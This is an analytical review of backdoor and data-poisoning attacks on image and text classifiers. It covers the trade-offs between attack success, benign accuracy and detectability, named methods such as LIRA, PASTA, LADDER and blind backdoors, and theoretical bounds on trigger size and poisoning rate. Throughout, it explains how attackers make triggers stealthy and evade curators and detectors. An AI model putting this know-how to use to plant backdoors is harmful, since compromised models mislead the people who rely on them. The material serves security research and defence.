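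Ordinary accuracy can be subject to a hard limit too. In Gu and colleagues' account, the user checks an outsourced model against a target accuracy, a*, which might come from a service agreement or from the accuracy of a simpler model trained in-house. For the attacker, this is the constraint R_s ≤ 1 − a*. Suppose a* is 93.5%. Trigger B leads to 93% accuracy, so the user rejects the model, even though B's total is lower than A's (0.21 against 0.38) with both weights at 1. Accuracy above the target doesn't help the attacker, but the weighted sum still falls with every further improvement. The attacker can't see the user's held-out images and so would want some margin.

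Constraints can also select compromises that a weighted sum never would. Suppose a third trigger, C, has risks of 0.065, 0.08 and 0.18. An attacker who sets λ1 = 1 and tolerates a perceivable risk of up to 0.20 would choose C, because A exceeds the limit and C's other two risks add up to 0.145, against 0.19 for B. But no pair of weights gives C the lowest total. The averages of A's and B's risks are 0.065, 0.07 and 0.16, none of which is higher than C's, so either A or B always has a lower total than C. This is one reason to consider methods that avoid fixed weights.

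### Why the weights have no natural unit

R_s is a fraction of ordinary images, R_b a fraction of triggered images and R_p a fraction of poisoned training samples. The three risks are therefore not directly comparable, even though all of them lie between 0 and 1. The mathematics does not determine how many misread digits should count as much as one detected sample.

The meaning of λ2 also depends on the detector, D. Xia and colleagues interpret R_p as whether a poisoned sample's label matches its true label. Under that interpretation, their clean-label attack has an R_p of zero, so raising λ2 from 0.1 to 100 would not change its total risk. If D is instead a curator who looks at the images, the same increase could rule the attack out.

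When attackers replace the detector with the size of the pixel change, the weight λ2 depends on the scale of the pixels as well. In an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a patch that changes nine pixels by 200 levels each has a size of 600 under the usual Euclidean measure, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness is stored as a number from 0 to 1 instead, the same patch has a size of about 2.4, so λ2 would have to be 255 times larger to have the same effect.

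The choice of measure can reverse which of two triggers ranks as larger. A faint pattern that changes all 784 pixels by two levels has a Euclidean size of 56, far below the patch's 600. Measured by the number of altered pixels, the pattern is larger, with 784 to the patch's 9.

A fixed weight also assumes that each additional detection is equally bad for the attacker. Out of 150 poisoned samples, the detector would catch about 45 with trigger A and three with trigger B. This gives B a large advantage in the weighted sum, but a curator who finds one stamped image may well search for others or throw out the whole dataset. If detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one of trigger B's samples is about 95%, so an attacker facing such a curator would gain little from choosing B. For that attacker, the probability of at least one detection would be a better measure of risk than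 R_p.

### Priorities of the attacker, harm to the victim

The three risks in the objective are failures from the attacker's point of view, whereas "risk" in security usually means possible harm to the victim. A low backdoor risk is bad for anyone who relies on the model. The weights therefore describe the attacker's priorities and don't measure how much damage a successful attack would do.

The objective is for choosing an attack on a given task, and its totals can't rank the dangers of attacks on different tasks. Gu and colleagues' single-pixel attack on digits had a standard risk of at most 0.007 and a backdoor risk of at most 0.001. Their yellow-square attack on stop signs had risks of about 0.11 and 0.10. The digit attack therefore has the lower R_s + λ1·R_b for any λ1, yet Gu and colleagues call a backdoored digit reader "hardly a serious threat", while a car that mistakes a stop sign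 for a speed-limit sign might drive straight through a junction.

A defender needs other measures. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the security risks of machine-learning models, uses the extent of the damage and the effort an attack requires. The combined objective doesn't include effort, such as the time it takes to design a trigger. *RMF* calculates damage from figures such as accuracy, precision and recall, so it doesn't measure real-world consequences either. It also acknowledges that there is too little comparable data to present the resulting risk plausibly.

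## Choosing the trigger and the model together

The examples so far treated each trigger's risks as known in advance. In practice, how well a trigger works depends on the model, and the model depends on the trigger in its training data. With a fixed trigger, such as the black square, only the parameters w are unknown, and ordinary training on the poisoned dataset finds them. If the attacker also searches for the trigger t, the best choice of w depends on t, and vice versa.

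### One problem inside another

Li and colleagues write the case with an unknown trigger as a two-level problem, in which the solution of one minimisation appears inside another:

minimise over w: R_s(D_t − D_s; w) + λ1·R_b(D_s; t*, w) + λ2·R_p(D_s; t*, w)

where t* is the trigger that minimises R_b(D_s; t, w)

The outer problem chooses the model, and the inner problem finds the most effective trigger for that model. As printed, the inner problem contains only the backdoor risk, so the perceivable risk does not affect the choice of t*. Suppose triggers A and B have the same backdoor and perceivable risks with the current model as in the previous section. The inner solution is then A, the more effective trigger, however large λ2 is. If the inner problem minimised λ1·R_b + λ2·R_p instead, the solution would be B, the better-hidden trigger, once λ2 exceeded about 0.36 (with λ1 = 1).

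The outer problem contains R_p, so λ2 could have an indirect effect by favouring models whose most effective trigger is hard to see. Using this effect requires working out how t* changes with w, which takes a lot of computation. Several methods in the survey instead alternate between improving the trigger and improving the model, keeping the other fixed each time. R_p is constant while the trigger is fixed, so λ2 has no effect on the model updates. The same methods penalise the trigger's size while searching for it, so the printed formula leaves out part of what they do.

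Adding λ2·R_p to the inner problem would fix the formula but make the second level unnecessary. R_s doesn't depend on t, so finding the best trigger for each model and then the best model gives the same answer as minimising the original combined objective over t and w together.

The suitable order of nesting depends on what the attacker controls. The 2019 work on steganography and regularisation nests the victim's training inside the attacker's choice of trigger. This suits an attacker who supplies only data, because the victim trains on that data afterwards, whereas the survey's order suits an attacker who controls the training.

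### A learned trigger with a hard limit

Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), studied an attacker of this more powerful kind, who trains the model and hands it over finished. Their trigger is a second neural network that produces faint noise for each image, so that x′ = x + g(x) and the pattern differs from image to image. The problem becomes:

minimise over w: α·(loss on ordinary images) + β·(loss on triggered images)

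where g minimises the loss on triggered images, subject to no pixel changing by more than ε

LIRA is a bounded attack because its inner problem again optimises only for effectiveness, but within a limit ε that excludes conspicuous triggers.

A larger weight α made the model reach its final accuracy on ordinary images sooner, and a larger β did the same for triggered images. Doan and colleagues found that the final results were the same either way, as would be expected if the model had enough capacity for both tasks, so they set the two weights equal. Performance also changed little when they varied ε over a hundredfold range.

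With a single target label, attack success rounded to 100% on four image datasets, and benign accuracy was similar to that of clean models. With the all-to-all target, which moves each label up by one, success on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of photographs, was only 59%. This is close to the benign accuracy of 58% because the model has to recognise what an image shows before it can reliably choose the next label.

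Doan and colleagues also asked 40 people to tell 25 traffic-sign images from their triggered versions, after explaining how the attack worked. The testers flagged 39% of the triggered images and 40% of the clean ones, so they were guessing. For a visible patch, the figures were 91% and 6%.

### Two kinds of detectability

A person looking at pixels is only one possible detector. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, attack vision transformers, models that cut an image into square patches and calculate how much attention each patch should pay to the others. A trigger can be too faint to see and still draw an unusual amount of attention, which a defender with access to the model could notice. The objective therefore has a separate term for each:

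minimise over t and w: L_c(w) + L_bd(w, t) + α1·L_attn(w, t) + α2·L_vis(t)

L_c and L_bd are the losses on clean and triggered images. L_vis measures how much the trigger changes the pixels, and L_attn measures how much it changes the model's attention. L_attn depends on w as well as t, whereas the survey's D(x′) depends only on the image. An attacker who controls training can therefore reduce this kind of detectability by changing the model without changing the trigger.

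Liu and colleagues argue that minimising everything at once tends to get stuck in poor solutions, because each change to the trigger alters the loss for the model and vice versa. They split the problem in two:

- Inner problem, over t: L_bd + α1·L_attn + α2·L_vis
- Outer problem, over w: L_c + L_bd + α1·L_attn

In this formulation, unlike the survey's, detectability affects the choice of trigger. The algorithm alternates between the two problems, working briefly on each. The terms missing from each problem's objective stay constant while the algorithm works on that problem, so this amounts to minimising the joint objective in turns. The two-level form therefore changes how the problem is solved more than it changes what is being minimised.

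PASTA's success rate averaged 99.13% over four datasets, wherever in the image the trigger appeared. Benign accuracy fell most on ImageNet, to 73.38% from 77.34% for a clean model. That is a drop of 3.96 points, although the paper's text gives the largest drop as 2.96. Liu and colleagues also re-tested LIRA on transformers. It succeeded 100% of the time, slightly more often than PASTA, but on a ten-class subset of ImageNet its changes had a Euclidean size of 27.5, against 2.1 for PASTA. Some of that gap arises because LIRA alters the whole image, while the PASTA figure is for a trigger in one patch.

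The weights mattered far more here than in LIRA. When Liu and colleagues raised both across the range they tested, attack success fell from 99.7% to 10.8%, which is about chance for ten classes, while benign accuracy stayed between 89.0% and 93.4%. Raising the weight on one kind of detectability did little to reduce the other, so a single R_p would hide the difference between them. Liu and colleagues chose weights that differ by a factor of 200, which reflects the units of the two terms rather than their relative importance. The weights are easy to confuse because α1 multiplies the attention term in the main text and the visual term in the appendix.

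### Compromises that no weights can reach

Careful tuning can't solve every problem with weights: no pair of weights would select trigger C in the previous section. The reason is easier to see when only two risks vary. Suppose three triggers lead to the same standard risk but differ in the other two:

| | R_b | R_p |
|---|---|---|
| Strong trigger | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Middle trigger | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Faint trigger | 0.40 | 0.02 |

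No trigger beats another on both risks, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of solutions in which improving one aim means worsening another. With λ1 = 1, and leaving out R_s, the totals are:

- Strong: 0.02 + 0.40·λ2
- Middle: 0.25 + 0.25·λ2
- Faint: 0.40 + 0.02·λ2

With λ1 = 1, the middle trigger has a lower total than the strong one only if λ2 is above 1.53, and a lower total than the faint one only if λ2 is below 0.65. No value of λ2 meets both conditions, so the middle trigger never has the lowest total. The best choice switches directly from the strong trigger to the faint one as λ2 passes 1. Changing λ1 doesn't make the middle trigger the best choice, because only the ratio of the weights matters here.

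On a graph with the two risks as axes, solutions with equal totals lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line as far towards zero as it can go while still touching an available solution. The middle trigger lies farther from zero than the line joining the other two, in a dent that makes the front non-convex. If both its risks were 0.15, it would lie closer to zero than that line and have the lowest total for any λ2 between 0.52 and 1.92.

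Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) saw a similar jump in *LADDER*, an earlier paper from the same group. On CIFAR-10 they minimised α times the training loss plus (1 − α) times the trigger's size, repeating the experiment ten times for each α. As α rose, the attack failed less often and the trigger grew. Nearly all of the change happened between α = 0.425 and α = 0.475, and around 0.45 the trigger's size varied widely from run to run. A dent in the front could cause this, but so could an optimiser that converges to different solutions on different runs. The experiment is good evidence that effectiveness and stealth conflict, but weaker evidence about the shape of the front.

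The conflict between effectiveness and stealth also depends on which triggers are available. In another test, Liu and colleagues used random noise as the trigger and placed it in the coarse, medium or fine detail of the image. In coarse detail, making the noise four times larger raised attack success from 86.1% to 99.0%. In medium and fine detail, success was at least 99.96% at every size, so using less noise for stealth barely reduced effectiveness. But blurring, compression and other routine processing damage coarse detail less. After such processing, the smallest noise still worked 81.5% of the time in coarse detail but only 30.6% in fine detail. The survey's three risks don't include robustness to processing, but in this test the attacker had to choose between effectiveness and stealth only because of it.

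### Letting the gradients set the weights

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who tampers with the code that computes the training loss but sees neither the data nor the resulting model. Good weights for the loss terms depend on both, so the attacker can't tune them and the code has to compute them during training.

It does so with an existing method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm. Let g_m be the gradient of the loss on the model's main task and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss. The algorithm finds the coefficients α0 and α1, both at least zero and adding up to 1, that minimise

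‖α0·g_m + α1·g_b‖²

The method finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. It can include a third loss, for detectability, in the same way.

A model with just two parameters shows why the shortest average is useful. Let g_m = (2, 0) and g_b = (−1, 1). Training moves the parameters opposite to the combined gradient. For a small step, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the combined one.

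| Coefficients (main, backdoor) | Combined gradient | Fall in main loss | Fall in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 (shortest) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With equal coefficients, the main task improves but the backdoor makes no progress. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients reduces both losses at the same rate. If its length is zero, no small step can reduce both losses.

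Because the coefficients change during training, the method can end up in a dent that fixed weights would miss. But the attacker doesn't choose the compromise, which depends on where training starts and the path it takes. The scale of the losses still matters. If the backdoor loss in the example were multiplied by ten, the new coefficients would make the main loss fall ten times as fast as the original backdoor loss.

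Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on a model that reads two-digit numbers, with one trigger that makes it add the digits and another that makes it multiply them.

| | Main task | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Equal fixed weights | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| Gradient balancing | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

The gain on the main task is about 1.6 points, although the text describes it as at least 3%. The table covers only one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could do by tuning them.

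### Searching for many compromises at once

LADDER is designed for an attacker who supplies data and knows nothing about the victim's model. It uses an evolutionary algorithm on a population of candidate triggers, which avoids adding the aims into a single score. In each round, the algorithm makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering existing ones, then scores them all. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The algorithm favours triggers that no other dominates, so over many rounds the population moves towards the Pareto front. The attacker can score the candidates on a surrogate model, a stand-in trained for the purpose, so the algorithm needs no gradients from the victim's model.

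Each trigger gets three scores: the training loss, its size, and, as a proxy for robustness, its distance from the coarsest detail of the image. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.81% | 92.19% | 99.77% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.55% | 98.37% | 99.93% |
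| CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 92.82% | 99.99% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 54.60% | 54.20% | 99.54% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 79.20% | 79.57% | 99.90% |

The change to each image was roughly 5 to 11 times smaller in Euclidean norm than the change made by a BadNets patch. Repeating the search on CIFAR-10 while leaving out one aim at a time showed how much pursuing each aim worsened the results on the others.

| Aims in the search | Attack success | Trigger size | Success after image processing |
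|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.99% | 0.32 | 82.5% |
| Size left out | 99.85% | 3.51 | 93.8% |
| Robustness left out | 99.99% | 0.40 | 24.9% |
| Attack success left out | 94.83% | 0.20 | 64.6% |

Stealth and robustness clearly compete, since ignoring size made the trigger about 11 times larger and more robust. Basic effectiveness was easy to get: triggers chosen without regard to it still worked 95% of the time. (The main comparison in the paper gives a higher figure for success after processing, 90.2%, against 73.3% for the patch.)

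The first score still combines R_s and R_b with a weight, although Liu and colleagues present the absence of weights as an advantage. The score adds up the losses on clean and poisoned samples, so the weight depends on how many there are of each.

A plain search kept many impractical triggers, such as very faint ones that rarely worked, because no other trigger dominated them. The attacker therefore sets preferred scores, and the algorithm uses distance from them to decide which of the remaining candidates to keep. When the search ends, the attacker picks the trigger whose scores are closest to the best value found for each aim.

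Distance depends on units, just as a weighted sum does. In the three-trigger example, the best value of each risk is 0.02. The middle trigger is 0.33 away from the point (0.02, 0.02) and the other two are 0.38 away, so this rule selects the middle trigger, which no weights could reach. If R_p counted double, the distances would be 0.76 for the strong trigger, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.38 for the faint one, and the rule would select the faint trigger. The attacker now sets priorities in the selection step instead of in the objective. This still helps in practice, because the attacker can compare actual compromises before choosing, instead of guessing weights and rerunning the whole optimisation.

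### Triggers that suit only one model

An optimised trigger may exploit quirks of the model used to find it. Li and colleagues report that such triggers usually overfit to a particular architecture or to a model's parameters at one moment, and they list how to balance effectiveness and generality as an open question. Optimising the trigger against several models at once can partly remedy this, as can alternating carefully between optimising the trigger and training the model.

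This is a smaller problem for LIRA and PASTA, whose attackers deliver the same model that they used to optimise the trigger. An attacker who supplies only data can't be sure that a trigger found on one model will work on another. Liu and colleagues tested this for LADDER by optimising triggers on each of four architectures, including a vision transformer, and trying them on all four. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was between 99.07% and 99.97% for every pairing, and matching the architectures gave no consistent advantage.

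These results conflict with the survey less than they may seem to. LADDER's victim model trains on the poisoned data, so it learns the trigger afresh whatever its architecture, and two of the three scores don't involve a model. A trigger that relies on a weakness already present in one network is less likely to transfer to another.

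## Benign accuracy against attack success

In most measurements so far, a working backdoor doesn't add errors on ordinary inputs, although a weighted sum of risks might suggest a trade-off. Tajalli and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10, for example, always succeeded without reducing benign accuracy. R_s and R_b do trade off in some cases, mainly when the model can't easily tell triggered inputs from ordinary inputs that have a different label.

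### Where the conflict comes from

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues analyse a two-class problem with labels 0 and 1. The attacker controls only the data. Each training example has a probability ρ, the poisoning rate, of becoming a poisoned sample, which means that the attacker adds a fixed vector η (the trigger) to the input and sets the label to 0. The victim trains on a mixture of two distributions:

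μ_poi = (1 − ρ)·μ_cl + ρ·μ_bd

Clean examples follow μ_cl. Poisoned samples follow μ_bd, which has the same inputs shifted by η, all with the label 0.

If the shifted inputs land where clean inputs with label 1 also occur, the training data have conflicting labels there, and the best a model can do at each point is predict the majority label. Poisoned samples are rare overall, so they form a local majority only where the density of shifted inputs is more than (1 − ρ)/ρ times that of clean inputs. This factor is 19 at a poisoning rate ρ of 5% and 332 at 0.3%. It equals 1/λ1 for ordinary training on a dataset in which poisoned samples replace clean ones.

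A made-up example shows how the length of the trigger changes the picture. Suppose that class-1 inputs, measured along the trigger's direction, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the attacker poisons a share ρ of them. The best possible classifier then has these error rates on class-1 inputs:

| Trigger length | ρ | Ordinary inputs misread | Trigger fails |
|---|---|---|---|
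| 2 | 5% | 0.67% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.005% | 97% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.10% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 5% | under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.3% | under 0.001% | 0.05% |

At length 2, lowering one risk raises the other. Raising ρ from 0.3% to 5% makes the trigger fail less often, but the model misclassifies over 100 times as many ordinary inputs. At length 8, the two groups hardly overlap, and both risks are close to zero at either rate.

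### Bounds on the two risks

Wang and colleagues' risks are slightly different from R_s and R_b. On clean inputs, they compare the model's predicted probability of label 1 with the best possible prediction, so a model can have zero risk and still make errors if the classes overlap. On triggered inputs, they compare the prediction with 0. Both risks are averages over inputs and over random training sets. Let r_cl and r_bd be the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered inputs, and r_poi its risk on the mixture it trained on. The upper bounds are:

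r_cl ≤ r_poi/(1 − ρ) + C·[h/(1 − ρ)]^α

r_bd ≤ r_poi/ρ + C·[h/ρ]^α

The constants C and α describe how smoothly the loss function varies. The quantity h measures how widely the clean data spread in the trigger's direction. It is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean in that direction, using the class with the higher probability. The bounds apply only when the trigger is at least four times as long as the gap between the class means, measured in the trigger's direction. A trigger at right angles to that gap always meets this condition.

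The first term in each bound comes from averaging. Clean inputs make up a share 1 − ρ of the mixture and risk can't be negative, so their average risk is at most r_poi/(1 − ρ), which is its value if all of the mixture's risk falls on them. The same argument gives r_poi/ρ for triggered inputs.

| ρ | 1/(1 − ρ) | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.053 | 20 |
| 0.3% | 1.003 | 333 |

If r_poi is 0.001, the first term limits the clean risk to about 0.001 at both poisoning rates. It limits the backdoor risk to 0.02 at 5% but only to 0.33 at 0.3%, which is a very weak guarantee. These backdoor limits assume the worst case, in which every mistake falls on a triggered input. The patch attack's perfect success at 0.3% shows that the backdoor risk of real networks can be far lower.

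There are lower bounds too:

r_cl ≥ C₁·(ρ·g)^β − C₂·r_poi^(α/β)

r_bd ≥ C₁·[(1 − ρ)·g]^β − C₂·r_poi^(α/β)

Here g is the lowest density of clean class-1 inputs in a small region one trigger length from their mean, and β is another constant of the loss function. A higher poisoning rate raises the lower bound on the clean risk and reduces the lower bound on the backdoor risk, so there is a trade-off between the two risks in this part of the theory. But both bounds vanish as g approaches zero. With plenty of training data, r_poi is usually small, and what remains depends on how much the shifted inputs overlap with clean ones.

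### How large the trigger has to be

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's standard risk as the number of training examples grows. This criterion gets stricter with more data because the clean model improves.

For Gaussian data, meaning data that follow a bell curve in every direction, the overlap left by a trigger shrinks exponentially with the square of the trigger's length. If the clean model's risk falls like n^(−γ), where n is the number of training examples, the squared length has to grow in proportion to ln n for the overlap to shrink as fast as the risk. Going from 50,000 training examples to 5 million raises ln n from 10.8 to 15.4, so the trigger has to be only about 19% longer. The theorem gives one threshold above which the attack succeeds and another below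 which it fails. In the proof, the squared lengths at the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 16, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the attack succeeds for a wide range of trigger lengths.

The best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small. The corner of a handwritten-digit image comes close to this because it is almost always black. Photographs can have such directions even if no single pixel is constant, provided that only certain combinations of pixel values occur.

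The perceivable risk, R_p, can therefore depend heavily on the detector. Suppose some combination of pixels has a standard deviation of 0.1 brightness levels across clean images. A trigger that shifts it by one level moves the image ten standard deviations from the clean data, although nobody could see the change. R_p would be zero with a human detector and might be close to 1 with a program that measures this combination. A penalty on the size of the pixel change doesn't prevent this, because it limits visibility, not statistical separation.

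Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in four attacks on CIFAR-10. They divided the change in each dimension of the data by that dimension's standard deviation. WaNet, which warps images too subtly for people to notice, made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than the visible BadNets patch did. So did Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend, which were designed to make poisoned samples hard to separate from clean ones.

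### Testing the theory

Wang and colleagues first simulated two classes of points in a plane, with means six units apart on the horizontal axis. The variance was 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They drew 100 training points, poisoned them at a rate of 20%, and tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line between the means, from 0° to 180°. The classifier was a kernel smoother, which averages the labels of nearby training points. They tested it on 1,000 points and repeated the experiment 20 times.

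Longer triggers reduced the errors on both clean and triggered points. The backdoor error varied a lot with the trigger's angle and was lowest at 90°, the direction of least variance, where a trigger of length 3 spans 4.2 standard deviations, compared with only 1.7 horizontally. The error on clean points was fairly stable but rose at small angles. At 0° the trigger pushes points of the target class towards the other class, where their label differs from that of the clean points around them.

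The second experiment used real images, a 5% poisoning rate and a small square patch in the bottom-right corner. Wang and colleagues varied the brightness of the patch on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Brightness of patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: benign accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Digits: attack success | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10: benign accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
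| CIFAR-10: attack success | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

Benign accuracy and attack success mostly rise together, as the theory predicts. The digit results are more convincing than the CIFAR-10 results because the corner of a digit image is normally black, so the brightness of the patch equals the size of the change. In CIFAR-10 the patch replaces whatever the photograph shows, so a nearly black patch can change a bright corner more than a slightly lighter patch does.

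The result for the faintest patch on the digits is harder to explain. The corner pixels hardly vary, so a brightness of 1 should in theory be enough, but the network lost about 17 points of benign accuracy and the attack still failed on more than a quarter of the triggered images. A network that couldn't detect the patch at all would have followed the 95% majority, keeping its benign accuracy and giving the target label to only about a tenth of triggered images. This network seems to have partly learned the trigger, confusing marked and unmarked digits in both directions.

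The theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows, given a suitable learner. It assumes that the poisoned mixture is about as easy to learn as the clean data, which holds for a flexible method but can fail for a restricted one. Its other assumptions are milder. Far from each class mean, the data should become sparser with distance, and the loss should be reasonably smooth. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that the definition of success allows any constant multiple of the clean model's risk, so a "successful" attack might have a backdoor risk many times as high.

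### Stronger in training, weaker in use

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger triggers work better applies when the trigger is the same in training and in use. An attacker might only be able to use a limited trigger in practice, such as a sticker of a certain size on a road sign, but be free to choose the trigger in the training data. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* by fixing the test trigger and varying only the training trigger's strength.

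They found that benign accuracy kept rising with the strength of the training trigger, while attack success peaked and then declined. They proved this for a class of regularised linear models, in which training penalises large weights, and saw the same pattern in a neural network (ResNet-18) trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning. This happens because a small weight in the direction of a very strong trigger is enough to classify the poisoned samples, which leaves the model free to fit the clean data. If a weaker trigger is used after training, that weight is too small to change the model's prediction.

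For squared-error loss, the weight that the model gives the trigger's direction is approximately

A·s/(B + C·s²)

where s is the training strength and A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The numerator dominates when s is small and the denominator when it is large, with the peak at s = √(B/C). C is roughly proportional to the poisoning rate, so an attacker with fewer poisoned samples needs a stronger training trigger to reach the peak. Beyond the peak, R_s and R_b compete: any further increase in strength lowers R_s and raises R_b. Flynn and colleagues also found that low-variance directions are the most effective, in agreement with Wang and colleagues.

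### When the poisoning rate is very small

Measurements suggest that the poisoning rate affects R_b much more than R_s. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), benign accuracy stayed around 90% on all three datasets at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. Over that range, attack success rose from 0 to 60% on a hate-speech dataset, while on film reviews it was already close to 100% at a rate of 1% or 2%. Above 5%, additional poisoned samples brought diminishing returns and were more likely to attract a curator's attention.

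Backdoors can reduce benign accuracy more in simple models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in several kinds of classifier succeeded at least 96.7% of the time. Benign accuracy on handwritten digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, was 3.3 points, for a linear model at 20% poisoning.

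Wang and colleagues prove their theorems for a fixed ρ as the dataset grows. They leave open what happens if ρ shrinks towards zero, but conjecture that the outcome depends on both the data and the learning algorithm. Their example is a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. Ten poisoned samples can form a majority of 15 neighbours but not of 101.

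In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how much stronger the trigger must be to compensate for a lower poisoning rate, ρ. They compared a linear model with a single artificial neuron that can also learn one curved feature, both trained on Gaussian data. For a given attack success rate, the required trigger strength is proportional to ρ^(−1/2) in the linear model and ρ^(−1/4) in the neuron. Cutting ρ from 5% to 0.3% therefore requires a trigger about four times as strong for the linear model and about twice as strong for the neuron.

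The difference arises because a linear model can only tilt its decision boundary towards the poisoned samples, whereas the neuron can detect the trigger separately. If the clean linear model is 97.7% accurate, a 90% attack success rate at ρ = 0.3% requires a trigger of about 42 standard deviations. In the made-up example, the attack on the ideal classifier succeeded 91% of the time with a trigger of five standard deviations.

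In both of Seddik and Seddik's models, the loss of benign accuracy is proportional to ρ² when the poisoning rate ρ is small, so halving ρ cuts the loss to about a quarter. Each class's accuracy also changes in proportion to ρ, but these larger changes cancel out because one class gains about as much as the other loses. In experiments on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, networks free to learn new features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than networks with frozen features, which agrees with the comparison of the two models.

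### A single poisoned sample

The smallest possible poisoning rate is one sample in n training examples. At this rate, Wang and colleagues' bound for clean inputs works well, since the factor 1/(1 − 1/n) is only 1.00002 for 50,000 examples. Their bound for triggered inputs has a factor of n, which makes it too loose to be useful. Peinemann and colleagues therefore needed a different argument to prove that the backdoor works.

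Earlier proofs for a single poisoned sample assumed an attacker who knew the whole training set or the exact distribution behind it. Peinemann and colleagues' attacker knows only the number of training examples, the maximum length R of any input vector, a limit on the size of the model's outputs, and the model and training method. The poisoned sample points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to nearly all the clean examples, so they do little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned sample.

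For a linear classifier, let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poisoned sample and any clean example, ignoring signs. The clean examples' combined opposition is then at most proportional to nτR. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every triggered input receives the target label if the poisoned sample's length r satisfies

r > ½·[nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)]

Here C sets how heavily training penalises errors relative to large model weights. The required length can be very large. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, about 97% of random directions have a cosine below 0.15 with every image. With τ = 0.15, the poisoned sample would have to be about 150 times as long as the longest real image.

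If the attacker knows a direction along which the clean data have no component, τ is zero and the requirement falls to r > 1/√C, regardless of the size of the dataset. The optimal poisoned model then makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as the optimal clean model, because its weights split into two perpendicular parts and only one of them affects predictions on clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a column of zeros to their datasets. The clean and poisoned linear models gave predictions on 100 test inputs that were identical to two decimal places.

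The theorem for neural networks covers networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes that the layers are very wide and change only slightly in training, that the network has no biases (constant offsets), and that the attacker knows how sharply the output can change near the poisoned sample. Without biases, doubling an input doubles the output, so a strong enough trigger outweighs the rest of the input.

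The experiments covered seven datasets, including spam, phishing websites, digits and CIFAR-10, with the classification tasks reduced to two classes. On those tasks, a single poisoned sample gave complete attack success for both linear models and ReLU networks, with at most a modest loss of benign accuracy. The poisoned samples could be much shorter than the theorem requires. On three datasets, including CIFAR-10, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean input. However, the trigger added to CIFAR-10 images was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so every triggered input was at least three times as long as any real image.

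Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detectability out of their study, so they answer part of Wang and colleagues' question about vanishing poisoning rates, but only for λ2 = 0. A large enough trigger can make up for having a single poisoned sample, but it may be very easy to detect.

### Attacks that change only labels

The conflict between R_s and R_b is much harder to avoid if the attacker can't alter any images. In a clean-image attack, a dishonest annotator changes only some labels, so the trigger has to be a feature that already occurs in the data. As with the survey's green cars, ordinary test images can then activate the backdoor and count as errors. If 2% of images have the feature and the model mislabels all of them, benign accuracy drops by about 2 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' terms, triggered inputs lie where clean data are dense, so g can't be close to zero.

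*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several clean-image backdoor attacks on six image datasets. Earlier methods often lost more than 8% of benign accuracy on average to exceed 50% attack success. Raising attack success further reduced accuracy even more.

Mean benign accuracy can hide a large drop in a single class. When FLIP, an earlier method, moved images from a single source class to the target, mean benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class fell by 13.3. With ten equal classes, the source class accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.7 points. A victim who checked each class separately would have a good chance of noticing the drop.

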